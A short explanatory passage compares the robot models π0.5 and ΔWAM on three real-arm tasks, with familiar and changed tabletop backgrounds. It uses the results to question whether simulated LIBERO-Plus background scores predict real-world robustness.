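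Real-robot tests also give reason to doubt the simulated background scores. *ΔWAM* compares its model with π0.5, which scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus backgrounds. Researchers trained both models for three tasks on a real arm with a dexterous hand, then replaced the background of the tabletop. The scores measure progress through the task, from 0 to 1:

| Task | π0.5, familiar | π0.5, new background | ΔWAM, familiar | ΔWAM, new background |
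|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move ingredients | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cook a meal | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Two models with nearly identical scores on simulated backgrounds responded very differently to a real one, and ΔWAM kept its performance in two tasks but lost most of it in the third. Each score averages only three trials, so the exact figures are unreliable, but π0.5's drop from 0.73 to 0.10 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Seeker also performed worse on real backgrounds, based on 20 attempts per task. Both experiments changed the task's surroundings but kept the robot at its own workbench, which is a milder test than moving it to another room.
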